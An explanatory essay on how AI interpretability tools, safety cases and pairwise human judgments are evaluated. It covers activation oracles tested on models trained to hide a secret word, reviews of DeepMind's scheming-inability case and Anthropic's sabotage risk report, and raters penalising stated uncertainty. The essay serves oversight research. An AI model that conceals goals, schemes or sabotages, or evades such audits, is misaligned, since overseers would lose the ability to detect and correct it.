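In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to write and score descriptions of neurons automatically. One language model takes passages and a neuron's activations on them and writes a description of the neuron. In the next step, called simulation scoring, a model uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word, and the score is based on the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

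Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two simpler tests in 2024 because predicting a number for every word takes a lot of computation. In detection, a model reads the description and decides which passages activate the neuron. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some words highlighted and decides whether those are the words that activate the neuron.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used detection to test a new network designed to be easier to interpret. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description, then classified 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time for the new network and 56.5% for an ordinary one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

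A balanced test like this overrates broad descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to river names, and the description is "geography". The model would correctly accept all ten passages that name rivers and might wrongly accept only 5% of the others, for a score of 97.5%. But if only one passage in 1,000 names a river, then out of 100,000 passages the model would correctly accept 100 and wrongly accept 4,995. Only about 2% of the passages it accepted would activate the neuron.

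A description can also miss rarer uses of a neuron. If the neuron responds strongly to rivers and weakly to a few legal terms, a test that favours strong activations will rarely include the legal terms. *Sparse Transformer* chose its active passages in proportion to their strength, so it has this bias. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found significantly lower scores on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. An auditor may care most about the rare uses, since a harmful behaviour might appear in only a few situations.

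### The random-network test

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these scores show that a network has learned anything. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a single concept.

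Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores, but in the smallest models the random networks' features scored lower. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network new random noise in place of each word every time the word appeared. Features from this control scored close to chance, which shows that the test doesn't give high scores to everything.

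A high average score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. Researchers also need to compare it with the score for a random network, just as they need to know how well a reader predicts without an explanation.

The descriptions of a random network's features can still be accurate. A random network turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so one of its features can respond to the word "river", and a description can correctly say so. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained networks.

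### Models that answer questions about activations

Newer tools describe what a network represents at a particular moment, rather than what one neuron usually responds to. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether the text that produced the activations was positive in tone.

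The researchers tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Some of these models output hints about a secret word but had been trained never to output the word itself. When the oracle was given a model's activations and a direct question about the word, its answer was correct 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

The secret word is a good test because it doesn't appear in the text. In many other tests, an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, so an auditor learns nothing they couldn't get from reading the transcript. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that this *text inversion* explained many apparent successes. The oracles' answers were also often too vague to be proved wrong, and the oracles made things up when pressed for details.

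In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) created AObench, a set of tests for these problems that scores answers for vagueness and invented details as well as correctness. To make text inversion harder, they trained the oracle partly on questions where it received activations from the first part of a model's reasoning and had to answer about the second part.

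They also found that accuracy can miss useful information in an oracle's probabilities. One oracle answered "no" to almost every question about whether a model was flattering its user, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than random guessing. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

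Oracles rarely answer "I don't know." *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence was not informative, but agreement between its repeated answers was. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions remained, so the filter also removed more than half of the correct answers.

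### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

For most activations, nobody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by training two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is

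$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and as their scores rose during training, the descriptions also did better on five tests with known answers.

A description can identify an activation without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether the description contains enough information to find the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system sometimes named a particular Korean king when the input text mentioned only his dynasty. The claim is false, but it could still help the second model by pointing it to the right subject. The system made a substantial number of false claims about the input text, and the rate stayed about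 the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby words.

According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from a similar system by Chalnev identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but much simpler tools were better at classifying the same activations.

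Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can become less useful as reconstruction improves. Results on all their tests improved early in training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about how a model had solved a maths problem and when a piece of prose was written. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vaguer, so the researchers saved that reward for a short final phase, which made the claims more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

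One of their tests comes close to measuring faithfulness directly. A model answered a multiple-choice question after seeing a misleading hint, and the researchers asked the question again without it. If the wrong answer became right, the hint had caused the mistake. A grader then had to judge from the description whether the hint had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor the improved design raised the score much after the first stage, possibly because the activations contain little information about how the model would have answered without the hint.

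### What the reader already knows

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three kinds of tool, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, help predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. The readers were strong language models that also had the transcript. With the transcript alone, they reached an AUC of about 0.8, and none of the tools improved on that. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of the three.

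The tools may still reveal something. In Bazzani and Mossing's study, Qwen3-8B, a small model, usually guessed an author's age group, native language or historical period better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with the descriptions. So descriptions that help a weak reader might add little for a strong one.

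The score can also depend on whether the reader is a person or a model. Chen and colleagues found that on yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people's predictions about as often as people agreed with each other. But when Hase and colleagues made the predictions themselves, they were better than their model at predicting people's answers and worse at predicting other models' answers. A score from a model reader may therefore overstate or understate how much an explanation would help a person.

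Readers who predict without the explanation should still have everything else they would have in practice. If a safety reviewer will have the full transcript, a test that withholds the transcript could credit the explanation for information the reviewer would already have.

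## How can a safety rationale be graded when no outcome confirms it?

A safety rationale is usually an argument that some harm is very unlikely, and the outcome is a poor test of it. If a company argues that a serious accident is improbable and none follows, the argument may have been sound or the company may have been lucky. An accident wouldn't prove the argument wrong either, because events with a 1 in 1,000 chance sometimes happen.

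Suppose half of all safety rationales are sound and half are unsound. Systems with sound rationales have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year, and systems with unsound ones have a 5% chance. If a system goes a year without a serious accident, the probability that its rationale is unsound falls only from 50% to 48.7%.

### How many good outcomes are enough?

Outcomes are more useful when testers can repeat the situation many times without hurting anyone. Imagine a hospital that wants to offer patients a chatbot for questions about medicines. The developer claims that it recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and testers hold simulated conversations to check. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of $n$ independent conversations without a failure would be $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence in the developer's claim, that chance must be no more than 5%,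 so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The testers therefore need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 in total. To support a claimed rate below 1 in a million, they would need about 3 million conversations without a failure.

The conversations also have to be independent and resemble real ones. If the testers use 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions, and the chatbot responds the same way to every rewording of a question, they have only 30 trials. Finding no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Nobody can run even one real trial of a catastrophe, so reviewers have to judge the reasoning.

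### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often divide a safety case into three parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, *claims* are statements about the system, its users or its surroundings, *evidence* is data such as test results, and *arguments* are the inferences that connect evidence to claims, or smaller claims to larger ones.

An objection to any part of a safety rationale is called a *defeater*, and there are three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is an argument that the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

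In one hypothetical example from the same paper, a developer claims that it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The argument gives a time limit for each of three tasks. The limits add up to seven days only if each task starts as soon as the previous one ends. The developer states this as a separate condition, so a reviewer who doubts it can challenge it directly.

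Britain adopted safety cases partly because detailed safety rules had worked badly. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a British committee concluded in the 1970s that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. A structured argument also makes experts' judgments explicit, so outsiders can examine them, according to *Support for argument structures review and assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011).

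### Two arguments for one claim

The hospital chatbot's developer could defend the claim that it will never lead a patient to take a dangerous dose in at least two ways:

| | Argument from inability | Argument from checking |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The chatbot can lead a patient to a dangerous dose only by stating an amount | Patients see only answers that a pharmacist has approved |
| Premise | The chatbot never states an amount | The pharmacist never approves an answer that could lead to a dangerous dose |
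| Evidence | Tests of the chatbot's answers | Records of the pharmacist's decisions |
| Objection | "Take twice as much as usual" states no amount | A tired pharmacist may miss a mistake |

Both arguments are valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They share no premises, evidence or objections, so a grader who used one as a reference for the other would find nothing in common.

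The developer could also offer both arguments. If each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But a pharmacist who trusts the chatbot might check less carefully, and then both arguments could easily fail together.

### Reviewing a real safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model could do this only if it was as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and had a basic understanding of its own situation. It used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

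The reviewers praised DeepMind for presenting its argument clearly, publishing its tests and listing some objections itself. But they couldn't tell exactly what it was claiming. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. DeepMind also hadn't explained whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

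The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. These cases show how much damage a single approved change can do. Both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate harm. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

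To judge whether evidence is relevant, a reviewer can ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true:

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

Suppose a model fails a test of some dangerous ability. If a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time and a model with it only 10%, failure is 9.5 times as likely without the ability, so it is good evidence that the model lacks it. If a model with the ability would also fail 80% of the time, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools, failure is only about 1.2 times as likely without the ability, so it is weak evidence.

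Barrett and colleagues gave their judgments in words rather than probabilities because they thought probabilities would be too subjective. They found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the relevant abilities in those tests, but weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

The reviewers also made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm. It included ordinary unreliability, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant its argument to cover mistakes. DeepMind had listed objections to its own case, but it hadn't estimated the risk those objections left or explained why that risk was acceptable.

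The six reviewers spent about four person-months on this review. They found gaps in the argument, but those gaps don't show that Gemini was dangerous. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research.

### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

A developer who writes a safety case usually starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then looks for support. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, out of a safety case.

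One way to grade a safety rationale is to have someone else argue against it. Following a suggestion by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy. They wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments against relying on the safety case. In one, they argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't on their own justify a high-stakes deployment. They also recommend that reviewers form their own views of the main risks before reading the developer's, so that the developer's views don't influence them.

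This only partly solves the problem. Reviewers who try to find fault will find some in almost any long argument, so the number of objections is a poor measure of how weak the argument is. Structure makes a biased step easier to find than in an ordinary essay, but it doesn't remove the author's bias.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether Anthropic had presented the evidence for each major claim clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It also rated each objection as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for those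 likely to affect Anthropic's main conclusion.

METR agreed with that conclusion and had no critical objections, but it disputed some of the evidence. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick the model as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, and METR thought the two were largely unrelated. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. A reader who grades only the final report won't see how much the review contributed.

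METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes these assessments, which assume that Anthropic makes the corrections it planned:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
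| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted the first claim and the last, but wasn't sure that the first was enough to establish the last.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

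Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR warned that questioning only these employees could make the results look more reassuring than they should. It had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also lacked the expertise to investigate Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

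Besides its own tests, METR relied on months of public use of the model without any credible report of it automating a field of research. This is a good use of an outcome, because many people would probably have noticed if the model had done so. Months without an accident would be much weaker evidence that a rare accident won't happen.

Reviewers may have to choose between access and independence. Anthropic gave METR confidential material but could veto publication of the review. Anthropic removed nothing from the review and let METR say publicly that it was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and didn't need its confidential material, but they couldn't see any unpublished safety analyses.

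Outside review is also still optional in some cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but hadn't, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Grading a real audit

An audit of a real company has no planted answer, so a grader has to examine its reasoning in the same way. If auditors report that they found no serious problem, the grader should ask how likely they were to find one if one existed. Tests with planted behaviours can help estimate this, but only for problems similar to the planted ones.

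The report should also make clear what the auditors examined and what readers can't see. METR stated that its audit of four AI companies covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. It also wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had no further redacted information important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know what it is vouching for.

### Can confidence be a number?

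Neither Barrett and colleagues nor METR calculated how much confidence an argument deserved, but others have proposed techniques for doing so. In a 2017 journal article, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of these techniques. They made slight changes to the inventors' examples and got implausible results from nine of the techniques. They had no worked example to reproduce for two of the other three, and the example for the third wasn't suitable.

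One technique scored the support for a system's safety at 0.801 when there was good evidence about all 21 of its hazards. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence for one hazard with strong evidence that the developer had not eliminated it, and the score fell only to 0.765. When they also relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.079, although the relabelling changed neither the system nor the evidence about it.

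Another technique used a questionnaire to decide whether to trust a list of hazards. One question was whether there was information about the staff's competence. Thorough records of two engineers' incompetence would count as a yes, so they could help the list earn a very high score.

Simple multiplication, by contrast, gives long arguments low scores even when every part is strong. If an argument needs all its parts to be true and they are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of confidence in the parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied this rule to a seven-part fragment and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% in each part. With 100 parts at 99% each, confidence in the whole would be only 37%.

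In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) proposed combining probabilities with checks of an argument's logic, the objections to it and the remaining risks. They have since answered Graydon and Holloway's criticisms. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that reviewers should calculate a number only after they have accepted the logic and dealt with the objections. Strong evidence that a hazard had not been eliminated would then stop the review, even if 20 other claims were well supported.

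They also no longer recommend multiplication for general use. Their new formulas depend on how the parts of an argument are related. For example, two different methods of finding the same bugs can make confidence in the whole argument higher than confidence in either part.

This is a good answer to the example with 21 hazards, but it makes the result depend heavily on which claims the reviewers initially accept. Avoiding known counterexamples also doesn't show that the numbers are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

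### Would two reviewers agree?

Graydon and Holloway argue that a technique isn't measuring confidence if different people apply it to the same argument and get very different results. In 2016 they listed agreement between users among the things researchers still had to demonstrate.

The nearest evidence they describe is an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated how strongly an argument supported its conclusion on a five-point scale, then rated the same argument again later. The typical difference between a student's two ratings was 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. Experienced reviewers may be more consistent, and these figures don't show how much the students disagreed with one another. But if one person's rating can change by a whole point, a small difference between two reviewers' ratings is weak evidence that they disagree.

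Some disagreement may also be legitimate. Experts often disagree about the merits of AI safety research proposals. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of collections of rated arguments, holds that several assessments of the same argument can be valid. This makes sense for questions such as how much risk is acceptable, but less so for whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so reviewers should record the two judgments separately.

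### Short rationales and written policies

AI systems also write one- or two-sentence rationales for refusing or allowing a request. A grader can compare these with a written policy, mainly checking whether the policy supports the decision and whether the rationale describes the request accurately and applies the right rule. In 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a training method in which a model grader received the relevant safety policy and scored answers against it.

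Suppose the hospital's policy lets the chatbot repeat information from a medicine's packet but not recommend a dose for a particular patient. A user asks what daily limit is printed on a packet of paracetamol, and the chatbot answers. It might justify answering on the grounds that the policy allows packet information, or that the question isn't about a particular patient, and either rationale should pass. If its rationale were instead that paracetamol is harmless at any dose, that would be false and dangerous, but a grader who checked only the decision to answer would miss the error.

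The policy won't settle every case. If the user asks whether the printed limit is safe for her mother, who has liver disease, one grader might want the chatbot to refuse because the question concerns a particular patient. Another might want it to repeat the packet's warning about liver disease. Both readings are reasonable, so the hospital should clarify the policy before it marks either decision wrong. A rationale can follow the policy and still lead to harm if the policy is bad.

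Outcomes are more helpful here than for a company-wide safety case, because the chatbot makes many similar decisions. The hospital could have a grader check a random sample of 3,000 decisions. If the grader never made mistakes and found no errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000. If the grader missed half of all errors, the hospital would need a sample of about 6,000 for the same confidence.

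## What do pairwise human judgments measure?

People find it hard to give consistent marks. The students in Cyra and Górski's experiment often rated the same argument differently the second time. Researchers who need human opinions therefore often ask for a *pairwise judgment*, a choice of the better of two outputs, so the rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 means.

A rater's standard can also drift in one direction. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in a weekend contest about responding to AI incidents. The judges used a written rubric to score impact, method and presentation from 1 to 5. Schipper's average score for presentation rose from 2.50 for the first four reports to 3.25 for the last four, and the other two averages rose less. The later reports may have been clearer, and eight are too few to tell. But after rereading the first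 four, Schipper decided that two of the early judgments had been too harsh.

Drift in a rater's strictness matters less in a comparison, because the rater applies the same standard to both texts. Two raters can also agree on every comparison even if one rarely gives a mark above 3 and the other rarely gives one below 3.

A pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either text is good enough. The contest's rubric required a report to acknowledge its limitations to score 3 or higher for method, so Schipper could hold back any report that didn't. If both reports in a pair hide their limitations, the comparison still produces a winner. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 28 for eight reports to 9,045 for 135.

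### From choices to scores

Researchers usually turn choices into a ranking with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score $s$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A program then finds the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. Raters don't have to compare every pair, because comparisons of A with B and B with C are evidence about how A compares with C.

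The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess players, uses the same curve with a different scale:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, A's expected win rate is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs to human critiques 62.8% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 91 points. Only the differences between ratings have meaning, since adding 100 points to every rating would change none of the predictions. A high rating therefore doesn't prove that an output is good.

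When each rater votes only once, a win rate of 64% can also come from two very different situations. Every rater might find A and B nearly equal and choose A slightly more often, or 64% of raters might firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. Asking the same raters again would help distinguish the two. Raters with firm preferences will nearly always repeat their earlier choice, while raters who each choose A with a probability of 64% every time will repeat theirs only 54% of the time ($0.64^2 + 0.36^2$).

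### When majorities go round in a circle

Both formulas assume that a single number can represent how good an output is. That assumption fails if raters want different things. Suppose we add critique Z to X and Y from the running example. Z is a terse list that names four real flaws and makes five false claims.

| Critique | Real flaws | False claims | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 300 words |
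| Y | 2 | 2 | 100 words |
| Z | 4 | 5 | 200 words |

Three raters compare two critiques. One cares about truth and prefers the critique with the larger share of correct points. Another cares about coverage and prefers the one that identifies more real flaws. The third prefers the shorter one.

X beats Y by two votes to one, because it is more accurate and covers more. Y beats Z by two to one, because it is slightly more accurate and shorter. But Z beats X by two to one, because it covers more and is shorter. The majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, although no single rater has contradictory preferences. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in elections.

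The Bradley-Terry model gives all three critiques the same score, since each wins three of its six votes. It therefore predicts an even split in every comparison, but the real split is always two to one. Someone who sees only the scores would conclude that the raters couldn't tell the critiques apart. The scores also depend on how often the researchers compare each pair. X comes first if they compare X with Y much more often than the other pairs, and Z comes first if they mostly compare Z with X.

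Researchers can look for cycles by comparing the model's predicted win rate for each pair with the actual one. They can also ask separate questions about accuracy, coverage and brevity. In this example, each question gives a clear ranking, and whoever needs the critique can decide which ranking matters most.

### Length, style and confidence

Raters also respond to features that may have little to do with quality, such as length. For AlpacaEval, a 2023 test of chatbots, Xuechen Li, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues at Stanford collected four human choices on each of about 650 pairs of answers. One person's choice matched the majority of the other three about 66% of the time, and a rule that always picked the longer answer matched the human majority about 62%.

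People may have good reasons to choose longer answers, which often contain more useful information. But the result shows that a grader could look almost as reliable as a person on this test without reading the answers.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, has tried to remove the effect of style. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model:

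$$\ln \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = s_A - s_B + \beta \times (\text{difference in style})$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of a style feature on votes, and the program estimates it together with the scores. The researchers included length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, each with its own $\beta$. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Those models are outdated, but the method is still useful for any collection of pairwise votes.

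If a critique is longer because it identifies more real flaws, adjusting for length also removes some credit that it deserves. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to show raters the same points in 100 words and in 300.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested how assertiveness affects human judgments. They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowd workers marked with those that experts found. The crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported a related bias in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). In data that developers use to train chatbots, raters tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty.

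This is a serious problem for oversight, where an honest statement of doubt can be the most useful part of a report. A critic who writes "this may crash on empty lists, but I haven't tested it" could lose to one who states the same guess as fact. Training on such choices can teach a model to sound certain.

Schipper tried to keep style from influencing the other scores by counting each question towards only one score. For example, excessive length could lower a report's score for presentation but not for method. The rule is sensible, although one judge's experience can't show how well it works. It is also harder to apply when a rater makes a single overall choice, because the rater combines everything privately.

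### How TASTE collected expert preferences

Experts should be harder to impress with style, but they may still disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The researchers started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and wrote questions that might have inspired it. The researchers discarded questions that were too vague or gave away the original idea, and added some of their own. After further selection, they had 45 questions. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, using different summaries of earlier research to vary them. Several rounds of filtering by AI models, with some human review, left 135 proposals, three per question.

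Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher first worked alone and gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, along with separate scores for its goals and its approach. They also rated their confidence in each set of three scores as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each person could revise their scores.

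Baig and colleagues inferred researchers' preferences from their overall scores. If a researcher gave one proposal a 4 and another a 2, that counted as a preference for the first. These preferences can therefore still be affected by problems of marking, such as drift, even though the models choose between proposals directly.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. This prevents a persuasive partner from raising the agreement rate. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

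| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The main result is that agreement rose from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Agreement across all preferences was slightly lower after discussion, and agreement on strongly confident preferences before discussion was only 59%. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so the difference between 59% and 68% could be due to chance. Discussion may have helped people recognize which of their opinions are solid, but the data don't establish this.

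The final benchmark uses only strong-confidence preferences recorded after the discussions, and only pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. Among proposals for the same question, the two-point rule raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18. Baig and colleagues therefore added pairs of proposals written for different questions. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have been in 40 of 166. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

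Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues had to estimate how well a person would do on these pairs. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from one of the two people in the other discussion pair, then checked which proposal had the higher score. This matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 77% may be somewhat too low, because the two scores can come from people who use the scale differently. But those 50 pairs are little more than half of the benchmark, and they may be easier than the rest.

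### How the models did

Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of the 19 models in the study. The others all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test gives little evidence about which models are better than others. The gap between Fable 5's 60% and people's 77% is probably too large to be chance.

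Even Fable 5's lead over guessing is uncertain. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one scored 60% or more. Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. It scored only 48% when it did little reasoning, and its score also improved with more reasoning in a second version of the test, where it rated one proposal at a time.

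Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. The models tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

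A test based on results gives a very different impression of the best models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how efficiently they used computing power to make progress. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so the score depended on choosing good experiments and interpreting them. To reach the same result, the best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

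The contrast with Sherburn is a good reason not to treat a low score on TASTE as a measure of general research ability. It doesn't prove TASTE's researchers wrong, because Sherburn gave everyone a fixed problem, while TASTE also covers whether a problem is worth working on. A model could be excellent at the first task and poor at the second.

### How far to trust the labels

The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, based on 90 minutes alone with each group of 15 and another 60 minutes discussing them. That may be enough to notice an obvious weakness, but someone deciding whether to spend four months on a project would take much longer. Some researchers also judged proposals outside their specialties, and Baig and colleagues recommend giving future raters proposals closer to their expertise.

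The comparison between people and models isn't quite even either. The people talked to a colleague before settling on their scores, while the models worked alone. The models could reason at length, which may make up for some of this. Still, it is fair to conclude only that, on pairs one researcher felt strongly about, the models did worse than researchers who had talked to a colleague.

The filtering is harder to defend, because it removes the cases where experts differ. Strong-confidence preferences made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion, and the two-point rule removed most of those. Across all the proposals, two researchers agreed barely more often than chance. A model that reached 77% on the benchmark would therefore be about as good as a person at recognizing clear differences, but it might not help with an ordinary choice between two reasonable proposals.

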